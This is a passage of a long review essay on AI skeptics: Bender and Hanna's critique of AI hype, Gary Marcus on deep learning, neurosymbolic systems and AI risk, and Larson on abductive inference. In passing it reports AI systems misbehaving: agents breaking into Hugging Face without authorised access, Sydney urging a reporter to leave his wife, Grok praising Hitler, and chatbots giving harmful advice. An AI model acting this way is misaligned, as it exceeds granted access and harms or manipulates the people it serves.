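Some of these replies matter more than others to the book's practical claims. An employer considering replacing a translator needs to know how often the software makes mistakes, which the Othello experiment doesn't show. Training on checkable results matters more, because it improves models most at work such as programming, where the charge that automation is a poor imitation is weakest. It helps much less on a crisis helpline, where the quality of advice can't be checked automatically. And if software can be effective without understanding, it can also take people's jobs without understanding. That supports Bender and Hanna's warnings about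 work, but it undermines any argument for dismissing severe risks because machines cannot think.

### What the sales pitch does to work

Bender and Hanna define hype as exaggeration that makes people feel they must buy or invest early or miss out. Managers hear that competitors will overtake them, and teachers hear that their students won't be ready for work. AI sellers also invoke the old fantasy of a thinking machine. The rewards are large. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies, nearly half of everything they invested. In most of the book's opening examples, someone oversells a system, people rely on it, and then they or others get hurt.

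To show how AI affects work, Bender and Hanna use the example of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity with a telephone helpline. Its workers, exhausted by the extra calls during the COVID pandemic, voted to form a union. According to the book, the charity fired them two weeks later, in violation of labour law, and soon brought in a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, an activist, recorded Tessa advising her to count calories and lose one or two pounds a week, the kind of advice that encourages an eating disorder. The charity quickly withdrew the chatbot, but the helpline stayed closed.

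Maxwell's record is good evidence that Tessa gave dangerous advice and that nobody had tested it properly, but it can't show how often this happened. The case is also weak evidence about LLMs, since Tessa's creator had intended it to give a limited number of answers to a few questions. And if the charity wanted to get rid of a union, as Bender and Hanna believe, it had a reason to fire people whether or not it believed the hype.

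The film industry is a better example of how AI can lower pay even when it does the work badly. Before the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, studios planned to pay a lower rate for "rewriting" scripts made by AI. Bender and Hanna point out that writers would have received this rate even if they changed so much that the script was effectively new. A studio could therefore save money by starting with a worthless AI script. Bender says the same is happening to translators, who now get offers to correct machine translations for less money, although correcting them isn't correspondingly easier than translating from scratch.

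Bender and Hanna also argue that much of the automation is an illusion. "AI is always people", they write, meaning the people who label training data, rate answers and step in when systems fail. Amazon's "just walk out" shops, where customers seemed to pay automatically, relied on workers in India. The software may still do some of the work, but a buyer should ask how much of the saving comes from technology and how much from lower wages.

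### What it does to public services and science

In their chapter on social services, Bender and Hanna expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor students. A privileged few will use it under the supervision of attentive teachers, while the rest will get software instead of time with overworked teachers. They were answering a professor who had called AI potentially "the biggest equity opportunity we've ever had" in education. In LLRX's *Book Review*, a lawyer who once taught in a poor West Virginia school district complains that their only support for this forecast is the long history of educational technology. He thinks AI would have made him a better teacher. He also found that they never name the professor, Ethan Mollick, or mention his book on the subject, despite promising in their preface to give credit where it is due.

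The reviewer is right that the passage offers a forecast rather than evidence, though his own belief about what AI would have done for him isn't evidence either. Bender and Hanna have a better example in their first chapter, about something that actually happened. In August 2020, after the pandemic prevented exams, thousands of British students received A-level grades from a formula that took into account the results of earlier students at their schools. After protests outside the prime minister's residence, the government replaced them with grades based on teachers' assessments. But the formula was much simpler than anything sold as AI today, so the example is better evidence against automating such decisions than against chatbots.

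A chatbot run by New York City fits the complaint about hype more closely. It gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law, and the city left it online. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at NYU, called that decision "reckless and irresponsible" in the university's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

Bender has since added an argument about responsibility. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide who wins public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender says that if these decisions follow fixed rules, the government can automate them, and if they require judgement, elected officials are avoiding their duty. This is a strong argument because voters can't hold a chatbot accountable, however accurate it is.

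The example from science is Galactica, a language model that Meta, Facebook's parent company, released in November 2022. Meta advertised that it could, for example, summarise academic papers and write scientific code. The public demonstration lasted three days, during which scientists shared examples of its fabrications, including citations of papers that did not exist. This shows that Meta oversold the model, but scientists caught the problem before it did much damage. The example is also limited to one product from 2022.

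Bender and Hanna have a more durable objection to using AI for science. In a passage quoted by Walters (2025) in *The ouroboros of hype*, a review in the design magazine *Eye*, they say that AI's promoters think science consists only of ideas "rather than communities of practice". They mean that scientists also train one another, argue and decide what is worth knowing. A model could produce correct results without doing that work. But a correct result is still useful, so the objection concerns what kind of science people want and cannot show that AI contributes nothing to it.

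### Chapter 6 on doom scenarios

Chapter 6 takes its title from a line spoken by HAL 9000, the computer that disobeys its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bender and Hanna argue that "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "boosters", who expect paradise, both exaggerate what the technology can do and ignore the harm it does now. They call the stories that people tell to promote AI safety "fake scenarios".

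Bender and Hanna give several reasons for rejecting these scenarios. The first is that the stories come from fiction and myth. Their first chapter lists HAL, *The Matrix*, *Frankenstein* and the golem, a figure from Jewish legend that in some versions runs out of control. These origins may explain why people find the stories so gripping, but an old story can still describe a real danger. Bostrom's paperclip machine and the octopus that taps a telegraph cable are both thought experiments, so they should be judged by the reasoning they illustrate, not by whether they have happened.

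They also describe the fear as one of machines with minds of their own, and they think no such machine exists or is on its way. But Bostrom's argument requires only skill at pursuing goals, which a system could have without consciousness, and perhaps without understanding meaning in Bender's sense. To answer him, Bender and Hanna would need an argument that such systems can't pursue goals competently over long periods, which the octopus thought experiment doesn't provide.

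Bender and Hanna's complaint about numbers is fairer. The guests at the Senate forum were guessing, and the wide range of their answers is a reason to distrust any single one, including zero.

Finally, Bender and Hanna doubt that the people who warn of extinction mean what they say. In a passage that Walters quotes, they write that anyone worried about humanity's future should be working "as hard as possible to build political will to decarbonise" instead of building ever larger models that use more energy. The environmental harm is real, though the figure Bender reports for data centres, 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, covers all their uses. But this criticism applies best to people who build the models. Many who warn about AI want companies to stop building them, which would also save energy.

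### Questions, refusal and regulation

In the last chapter, on how to resist, Bender and Hanna want people to ask how a system was evaluated, who benefits from it, who suffers, where its data came from, and how its makers treated the workers who prepared that data. They avoid words that make software sound human, such as "hallucination" for an error, since only something that perceives can hallucinate. They ask companies to be open, and reject the excuse that the technology is too new to regulate, because the principles that should govern it are old. They also support collective bargaining and stronger rights over data, and advise people to refuse systems that are no good.

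The questions are useful even to people who disagree with the rest of the book. Hospital managers who think chatbots are brilliant still need to know who tested the one they are buying. Refusal is harder to recommend in general, because people who refuse give up more as the products improve.

### What they were saying in late 2026

Bender and Hanna were no less critical by the autumn of 2026. In *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* recorded on 8 September, they mocked recent essays on "superhuman AI" by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Sam Altman had announced the previous month that the world was already in "the Singularity", a term for the point at which machines transform life beyond recognition. The show notes also include praise for a ban on AI in New York City's schools.

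A month earlier, in *Working 9 to Hype* (2026), they had argued that executives who blame layoffs on AI are hiding job discrimination and the replacement of steady jobs with gig work. This follows from their view that AI can't do the jobs that were cut. If AI gets better at those jobs, their explanation will apply to fewer layoffs.

Bender and Hanna don't oppose all language technology. In *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), they and their guest Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, discussed how to develop software for Indigenous languages using the expertise of the people who speak them.

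In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), recorded on 16 November, Bender and Hanna said that voters in the American elections had widely rejected data centres and AI's promoters. They accused leading Democrats of responding by moving closer to the industry and to "AI safety" campaigners, whom they called grifters. Three days later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender gave an interview to the Seattle television station KIRO 7, *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). She asked regulators to pay attention to "the real harms", naming the environment, labour, education and healthcare, and to hear from people who live near data centres or whose bosses have replaced them with software.

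### How well the reasoning holds up

Walters views the book favourably. He thinks Bender and Hanna take machine learning seriously, though not the people who sell it, and he praises them for checking the sources behind bold claims. He sees the book as a plea for empathy with the people affected by automation. Their reasoning is best when they ask what a product does, what evidence supports it and who is harmed when it fails. The Albanian and Hollywood cases show that these questions matter even if the technology works.

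The critics object to how far Bender and Hanna go beyond this. LLRX's reviewer accuses them of confusing older systems, such as face recognition and credit scoring, with generative AI. The criticism is more serious because they themselves warn against lumping different technologies together. A false arrest in Detroit is a good reason to distrust face recognition, but it is not evidence about whether a chatbot can summarise a contract. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review on Substack, says that their description would have fit the AI of 2020 and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology. People can study how a product affects workers without using it, but they are badly placed to say that others get no benefit from it.

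LLRX's reviewer also thinks Bender and Hanna confuse how a system works with the results it produces. He describes an interview in which the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz told them that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short holiday in Paris. They advised him to look at French newspapers and ask Parisians for tips instead, although he speaks no French. Talking to strangers may make for a better holiday, but that is a preference about how to travel, and Kantrowitz had got what he wanted. Bender and Hanna condemn Tessa because it gave bad advice. By the same standard, good advice should count in a chatbot's favour, whether or not the chatbot understands language.

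## Why does Gary Marcus doubt current AI and still fear it?

Gary Marcus thinks current machines understand very little. This alarms him because people keep giving them more to do, and a machine that doesn't understand its job can make disastrous mistakes. Bender and Hanna agree that these machines lack understanding, but they think such machines pose no threat to humanity's survival.

### What deep learning lacks

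In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis question deep learning, the method behind chatbots and most other recent AI. A deep learning system is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, software adjusts these strengths until the network gives the right answers to a large set of examples. Marcus and Davis accept that this works well for recognising speech or labelling photographs.

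They complain that it needs far too many examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, learned from about 30 million games, many more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

What a network learns also transfers poorly to unfamiliar cases. Researchers at Vicarious showed this with a program that had learned to play *Breakout*, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. When they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, the program played much worse, though a human player would hardly notice the change. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus gives a newer example in which ChatGPT told him that one kilogram of bricks weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers. The usual riddle compares equal weights, and ChatGPT had apparently repeated its answer.

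Marcus and Davis attribute such failures to the lack of a model of the world. The *Breakout* program had learned which movements earned points when the screen looked a certain way, but it did not explicitly represent the paddle or the ball. People think in terms of objects, causes and time. Marcus and Davis illustrate this with a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder, in which a boy asks a man if he has lost his pocketbook and the man slaps a hand to his pocket. To understand why he does this, a reader must know that a pocketbook can fall out without its owner noticing, and that until this moment the man thought he still had his.

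Current chatbots easily answer questions about such stories, so networks can pick up more of this knowledge from text than Marcus and Davis expected. But Marcus doubts that networks can apply the knowledge reliably in new situations, and a right answer about one story doesn't show that they can. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said researchers should "stop putting all of our attention on" language models such as GPT-3, which he considered the wrong route to general intelligence and to AI that people could trust.

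### A rule for unfamiliar cases

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbols, meaning the explicit rules and variables found in algebra and ordinary computer programs. This is called neurosymbolic AI.

An example from his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) shows what the symbols add. Suppose someone tells you that 0010 goes with 0010, 0110 with 0110, and 1010 with 1010, and then asks what goes with 1111. Most people answer 1111, because they infer that the output copies the input. A simple neural network of the kind Marcus studied tends to output 1110. It has a separate output unit for each digit, and because the last digit was 0 in every example, the unit for that digit has learned to give 0 whatever the input. A symbolic program can store the rule "output = *x*", where *x* stands for any input, so it gets 1111 and every other untried string right. Today's chatbots have a different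 design and copy digits without trouble, so the example explains the idea but doesn't describe a current failing.

Symbolic programs have the opposite weakness. Somebody usually has to write the rules, and rules work poorly on messy input such as handwriting. In a hybrid, a network could turn a photograph of handwritten digits into symbols, and a program could apply the rule to them. But if the network misread a digit, the program would copy the mistake.

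Marcus accepts that neurosymbolic AI has limits. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he welcomes an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a neurosymbolic hybrid was nearly a hundred times more energy-efficient than its rival. But he adds that the hybrid was built for one purpose and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea". He has never asked researchers to abandon neural networks. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* recommends keeping deep learning as one tool among many, and Hendrix, in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as writing that "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own".

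### Do today's agents count as hybrids?

Many current systems combine a language model with exact tools that run code, search the web, or check every step of a mathematical proof. Marcus counts these systems as the hybrids he asked for. His main example is Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes and runs software. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says its core includes a huge set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. A month later, in a post on X, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product's success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

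Proof checkers are the best evidence for the division of labour Marcus had in mind, in which a neural network suggests ideas and a symbolic system guarantees that the logic is valid. A language model can propose a step that sounds right and is wrong, but the checker will reject any step that breaks the rules of logic.

Claude Code is a weaker example, because nearly all software contains if-then rules. If such rules were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, a chatbot attached to a spreadsheet would also qualify. Marcus and Davis had asked for explicit models of objects, causes and time, but much of the code around an agent manages files, permissions and tools. The choice of what program to write still comes from the language model. Critics on programming forums therefore accuse Marcus of replacing a bold claim, that language models are the wrong approach, with the much safer claim that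 they benefit from tools.

A commenter on Marcus's newsletter, who uses and admires Claude Code, raised a different objection. He had seen Claude Code write a single function of more than 3,000 lines, which a good programmer would have broken up, and concluded that it "still has no understanding what it is doing, neurosymbolic or not". If he is right, adding symbols has made the system more useful without giving it the understanding that *Rebooting AI* said was missing.

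Marcus also says that Claude Code's improvement didn't come from scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data. Someone could test this by comparing an old model and a new one, first with the same tools and then with none. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, because models and tools have improved together. Marcus was right that networks would benefit from exact tools. His 2021 advice to look elsewhere than language models has held up less well, since a language model is central to the product he now praises.

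Marcus is not alone in wanting more than language models. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* lists weaknesses that researchers see in current methods, including long-term planning, continual learning and reasoning about causes, and notes that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also suggests symbolic reasoning. According to a passage quoted in Neon Vagabond's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, investors have put almost all their money into neural networks, leaving little room to explore alternatives. Losing that room would be harmful even if Marcus's own alternative turned out to be wrong.

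### The dangers in Taming Silicon Valley

By 2024 Marcus worried less about which AI method would win than about companies selling the current one before it was ready. *Taming Silicon Valley* begins with the harm that generative AI was already doing or could soon do. Marcus describes criminals who clone a child's voice to fake a kidnapping, and pornographic fakes of Taylor Swift viewed tens of millions of times. A chatbot falsely accused a law professor in Washington of sexual harassment. Marcus also expects AI to take away people's jobs, privacy and control over their creative work, and to damage the environment. He told Calcalist (2023) that AI agents that lack any security knowledge would write code full of security flaws.

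Marcus worries most about disinformation. For his appearance before the Senate in 2023, a friend used ChatGPT to write a story about space aliens conspiring with Congress to keep humanity on one planet. It took a few minutes, and the chatbot made up officials, quotations from Elon Musk and leaked documents. This shows how easy such stories have become to produce, but not how many people would believe them. Marcus also says that a faked recording may have changed the result of Slovakia's 2023 election, though the evidence doesn't establish that it did. He has better evidence that chatbots can influence their users' opinions. In an experiment at Cornell University, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated chatbot shifted towards its views, often without noticing.

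### How companies win people over

According to Marcus, companies became more reckless after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day because it was repeating Nazi slogans. In February 2023 the company's new chatbot, Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Marcus expected Microsoft to withdraw it too, but the company made small changes and kept it available.

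He thinks companies get away with this partly by exaggerating. In the chapter that Fortune printed, Marcus recalls a Google video from December 2023 in which the Gemini model seemed to comment on a person's drawings as they were being made. Google had made the video from still images and added the voice later. Google's share price briefly rose 5 percent. Marcus also says lobbyists tell Washington that China will build the next great model first, which makes any regulation look like surrender.

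Other tactics delay regulation. Microsoft's chief economist argued in May 2023 that governments should wait until AI had done at least a little harm. OpenAI told the House of Lords that nobody could train leading models without copyrighted work, but didn't mention the possibility of paying for that work. Sam Altman told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, but didn't mention his stake in Y Combinator, an investment firm that owned part of OpenAI. Waiting for evidence of harm is a respectable position, even if Marcus thinks it a bad one. Altman's omission is more serious, because senators judging his motives needed to know about his indirect stake.

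### What he wants governments to do

Marcus makes eleven demands, which he calls non-negotiable. He says people should know how companies use their data, be able to refuse, and receive a share of the profits. Companies should pay artists whose work they use in training. He wants several layers of independent oversight, with new national and global agencies, and he supports the European Union's AI Act. He also asks the American government to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in case AI destroys many jobs.

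Some of these ideas go back to 2023. In a TED talk that April, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus called for a global non-profit organisation to regulate AI. On 16 May he testified beside Altman before a Senate subcommittee and described a "perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, widespread use, weak regulation and unreliable technology. He also argued for a national or international agency, which Altman also backed, according to TerraDaily.

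Not all of Marcus's demands depend on his view of the technology. Artists have the same claim to payment whether chatbots work well or badly, and a basic income would matter more if AI became good enough to replace most workers. The demand for outside testing is the most closely tied to unreliability, because nobody can tell from a company's demonstration how often a system fails.

### Is the book one-sided?

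In the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, Michael Rosen, a lawyer at the American Enterprise Institute, accuses Marcus of exaggerating AI's dangers and blaming software for its programmers' faults. For example, when Gemini drew black American founding fathers, Marcus concluded that nobody knows how to make reliable guardrails. Rosen replies that Google's programmers had chosen bad guardrails and that the company soon fixed them. He also says that developers have reduced false answers, that users have learned to be careful, and that Marcus offers little evidence that AI fakes do more damage than the distortions people were already producing.

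Rosen is right about the evidence on disinformation, where Marcus relies heavily on examples and forecasts. Rosen is less convincing about guardrails. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler, and xAI blamed a few small changes to Grok's instructions. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus infers that xAI was controlling its model by trial and error. Whoever chose the settings, a company doesn't have a reliable guardrail if it can fix a failure only after the public has seen it.

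They also disagree about who should make the rules. Rosen prefers guidelines that different kinds of companies adopt together and industry associations enforce. He suspects that the largest companies want government regulation because it would burden their smaller competitors. That is a real danger, and Marcus's proposed agencies would have to avoid it. But the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a leading company can neglect basic precautions even when its reputation is at stake. The members of an industry association have the same incentives.

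The charge of one-sidedness is also a little unfair to the book's tone. Marcus says in the introduction that he loves AI, thinks it could transform science and medicine, and doesn't want people to stop building it. Publishers Weekly's reviewer called the book "shrewd and levelheaded".

### Why a mediocre machine can be dangerous

In March 2023, Marcus explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* how his doubts and fears fit together. He wrote that he still didn't think language models had much to do with AGI, and that he wasn't worried about superintelligent machines in the near term. He was worried about what he called "Mediocre AI", unreliable AI that many people use and connect to other systems. He argued that a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world, because the harm an agent can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which often means what it has access to.

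Marcus argues that an AI system is dangerous if it makes mistakes nobody can predict and something important depends on it. A court case invented in conversation wastes a few minutes, but a chatbot advising a general could start a war by reporting an incoming missile that doesn't exist. When Marcus was writing, a company called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. He took this as a sign that AI systems were gaining access much faster than they were becoming reliable.

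Criminals are a second possible cause of disaster, and they don't need AI to be reliable. A fraudster can send a million AI-written messages and ignore the ones that fail. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Marcus describes a scenario in which people who have bet on a fall in share prices use AI to shut down America's power grid and internet. The government wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict grows into a war. Marcus suggests that people should estimate the chance of catastrophe as well as the chance of extinction. He defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1 percent of the population, which by his figures is about ten times the share that Covid killed.

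The war scenario shows how mediocre AI could contribute to an enormous disaster, but most of the steps are human decisions. Better communication between governments or a more secure power grid might prevent the disaster without changes to AI. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to protect the targets. Marcus differs from them mainly because he thinks governments must also restrict AI systems.

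### What he has said about extinction

Marcus has never thought extinction likely, but his estimate has changed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He amplified the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, and mentioned a 1 percent risk on Twitter. He explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that the figure was only a thought experiment, though the true number was "not 0%".

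After the Senate hearing, Marcus told a reporter that escalation to nuclear war was plausible. "Extinction? I don't know," he added, as quoted in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. He doubts it because people are resourceful and live all over the planet, so even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and he has repeated this argument ever since. But he conceded in the *p(doom)* essay that his failure to imagine how machines could kill everyone was poor evidence that they couldn't.

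In May 2025 Marcus debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, about whether the chance of doom was around 50 percent or below 1 percent, and argued for the lower figure. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put it at "maybe 3%". He raised his estimate because of Musk, not because of any new technical ability. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk had said that he would like to be alive to see what AI did even if it turned out badly. Marcus now thought that a powerful and reckless person could put poorly controlled AI into a worldwide fleet of robots. He still considered this unlikely, partly because he gave Musk almost no chance of building a billion robots that decade.

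Marcus gives no calculation for the 3 percent, so it is best read as a report of how worried he was that month. Still, a 3 percent chance that everyone dies is large, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he simply dismisses the risk.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus wrote in *Two dire warnings* (9 September) that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but gave a plausible account of dangerous thinking inside the laboratories. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over. He expects superintelligence eventually, but says that people who predict extinction still have to explain how it would lead to every human dying, and that they know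 little about how wars work.

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall agreed with Marcus that the experts' knowledge is narrow and, like Bender and Hanna, dismissed the insiders' probabilities as guesswork. That objection also applies to Marcus's own estimate of 3 percent. Marcus defended such estimates in 2023 on the grounds that governments have to decide how much to sacrifice for safety, and a rough estimate can help them even if nobody can justify its exact value.

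### Self-regulation and the prediction of deaths

Marcus's doubts about extinction did not make him trust AI companies more. In late September 2026 President Trump, who had called fears of AI a "hoax", signed an agreement listing voluntary steps for the companies. The agreement largely lets them police themselves, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). On 29 September, the day Trump met technology executives, Marcus argued against this approach on television in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

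On 5 October he went further and warned that AI would lead to deaths. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus thought the White House's plan left infrastructure vulnerable. Taken literally, the prediction is modest, since his book had already mentioned a person who died by suicide after a harmful exchange with a chatbot. An infrastructure failure that killed many people at once would be much stronger evidence for his view that voluntary rules are too weak.

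### Does better AI worry him more or less?

Marcus can consistently believe that AI is both unreliable and dangerous, but it is less clear what he should expect as it improves. He doubts that AI will cause human extinction partly because it isn't capable enough. In 2025, he wrote that Grok was "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination". This reason becomes weaker as models improve, which leaves him depending on human resourcefulness.

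Marcus once thought that better AI would be safer. In an older talk for Big Think, he said that a machine clever enough to hunt people for their metal would also have a lot of common sense, and that with a basic law against harming humans "we'll be OK". But a machine can understand what people want and still not do it, a gap that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis describes. By 2023 Marcus had noticed this problem in an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said that people would always set the machines' goals, and Marcus replied that LeCun was assuming what he needed to prove. Marcus now says that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines would try to dominate people.

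More reliable AI, the improvement Marcus most wants, would ease only some of his fears. It would make fewer disastrous mistakes in a hospital or a power station, but it would also be more useful to a criminal or a dictator. Marcus accepts this, and wrote in the same essay that even a superintelligence under full human control would be risky, depending on who controlled it. His case for regulation therefore doesn't weaken as the technology improves.

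Better AI is more of a problem for his claim that power matters more than intelligence. In his examples, people foolishly give a mediocre system access to something important. But OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to break into Hugging Face without being given access, and weaker agents would have failed. Keeping AI away from anything important is a sensible precaution against mediocre systems, but it protects less against systems that can get access themselves.

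## Does abductive inference stand between computers and general intelligence?

Erik Larson argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that general intelligence depends most on abduction, which even Marcus's combination of neural networks and symbols would lack. Larson says nobody knows how to give this ability to a computer.

### Three ways to reason about a wet street

TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, a review of Larson's book that includes an interview with him, explains abduction with an example. You leave home on a sunny morning and see that the street is wet. You first think of rain, but the pavement is dry, so you drop the idea. Then you notice a water truck parked down the road and conclude that it has just washed the street.

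- Deduction applies a rule to a case. If the truck always wets the street, and the truck has just passed, then the street is wet. The conclusion must be true if the premises are.
- Induction generalises from past cases. If the street has been wet every Monday for months, it will probably be wet next Monday.
- Abduction goes from an observation to a possible cause. The street is wet and the truck would explain it, so perhaps the truck has passed.

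The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its logical form. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be expected, so there is reason to suspect A. This is only a suspicion, because something other than A may explain C. But Peirce thought no other kind of inference "introduces any new ideas" (quoted in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a 2026 survey of research on abduction in LLMs by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues).

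### The argument step by step

Larson's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence requires abduction.
2. Abduction does not reduce to deduction, to induction or to a mixture of the two.
3. Older AI systems, which followed hand-written rules, rely on deduction. Machine learning relies on induction.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
5. So AGI is not in sight, however well AI does at narrow tasks.

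The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* recounts Larson's examples, which include Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits before he had much data to support it, and Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin, who works out from a few odd clues that an orangutan committed two murders. Larson follows Peirce in thinking that people also abduce all the time without noticing, when they follow a conversation or even when they recognise an azalea.

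He thinks hybrid systems fail for the reason given in the second step. He doesn't consider them useless, since he was himself combining GPT-3 with databases of facts to improve search engines, but he doesn't expect combining two kinds of inference to produce a third.

Larson disputes that human-level AI is inevitable, but he calls it a "scientific unknown" and leaves room for a breakthrough. His argument therefore has limited force against warnings of catastrophe, since people can worry about superintelligence if they think it is just reasonably likely.

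### Ranking explanations with Bayes' rule

Statisticians have a standard way to compare explanations. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone has seen the evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is how likely the hypothesis was beforehand, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The evidence is a wet street, a dry pavement and a clear sky. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that one of the three explanations is correct.

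| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of the evidence if true | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Water truck | 5% | 60% | 3.0% | 75% |
| Burst pipe | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 20% |

The products add up to 4 percent, which is P(E), and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. Rain had the highest probability before you looked outside, and it now has the lowest.

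But the rule can only rank hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Suppose a film crew had hosed down the road to make it shine on camera. The table doesn't include film crews, so the calculation gives them no chance and still gives the truck 75 percent. This is why Larson calls Bayesian networks, which apply such calculations to many connected causes, "abduction in name only".

He is equally dismissive of abductive logic programming, which researchers developed in the 1980s and 1990s. The programmer writes rules, for example that rain wets both the street and the pavement and that the truck wets only the street. The programmer also lists the assumptions the program may make. The program works backwards from the wet street to the assumptions that would produce it, and rejects any that conflict with other facts. Rain would have wet the pavement, which is dry, so the program selects the truck.

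Larson told TechTalks that this was only a variant of deduction. That is a little harsh, since the program reaches a conclusion that its premises don't guarantee. But he is right about the important limitation, which is that the program could never propose a film crew as an explanation unless the programmer had listed one.

### Is abduction really separate?

Peirce described abduction both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one. The philosopher Peter Lipton later treated these as two stages, in which people first generate a few candidates and then select the best. Bayes' rule and logic programming help with selection, so Larson's argument depends on the generation stage.

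The second step of Larson's argument is more controversial than he suggests. Salimi and colleagues report a long dispute about where induction ends and abduction begins. Some philosophers count abduction as a kind of induction, while Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that induction is a special case of inferring the best explanation. If either view is right, a system that learns by induction could still perform abduction. Larson could give up the claim about logic and say only that no known method of induction produces good hypotheses. His argument would then be a testable prediction about what machine learning can do.

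The first step is plausible but vague. The Wire Science objects that Larson never defines intelligence, although definitions vary widely between fields. The New Atlantis' reviewer worries instead that Larson concentrates too much on logic, and gives the example of a coffee mug on a desk. When a draught blows through the window, all that matters about the mug is that it can hold down paper. People notice this without first listing everything they know about mugs. On this view, a machine could be good at explaining things but poor at deciding which things need attention.

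### Nobody can program it, but can a machine learn it?

According to the publisher's description of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* on Open Library, "we haven't a clue how to program" abductive inference. That doesn't mean a machine can't learn it. Nobody can write down adequate rules for recognising a face either, yet networks learn to recognise faces from examples. Their developers know how to train them without knowing what rules they end up with.

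In his third step, Larson also confuses how developers make a system with what the system can do. Training is inductive, but the finished network may still carry out other kinds of inference. Evolution, for example, involves no hypotheses, but by preserving useful traits it eventually produced people who form them.

Larson's better reply is that with machine learning "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak". People often reach conclusions that no dataset contains. But the data for LLMs includes detective stories, doctors' case reports and long discussions of why a program crashed. These texts contain particular explanations and also show how people find them, so a model could learn the general method. The evidence has to show whether that method works on problems unlike any in the training data.

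Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that LLMs only appear to reason abductively. They say LLMs generate text from learned associations, and the text looks abductive because the people who wrote the training data were reasoning. As with Bender's argument about meaning, they may be right, but it may not matter much in practice. For example, a doctor who asks an LLM for possible diagnoses mainly needs the correct one to be on the list.

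*Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (Mind Matters, 2021) makes a bolder claim. It uses a theorem in logic to argue that any consistent set of data has infinitely many possible explanations. People face this difficulty too and still guess well, so a good guesser must somehow favour some explanations over others. The theorem doesn't show that only people can do this.

William Dembski, a mathematician who had found Larson's case "ironclad", changed his mind after an experiment with ChatGPT. In *Inferring the Best Explanation via Artificial Intelligence*, Dembski (2023) describes giving it a story about a pianist in a bar who suddenly has to stop playing. The pianist's best friend puts a gun to his head, and the pianist thanks him and plays on. ChatGPT suggested a medical condition that a fright could cure. When Dembski mentioned hiccups, it immediately explained the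 whole story, while Google's Bard could not explain it even with the hint.

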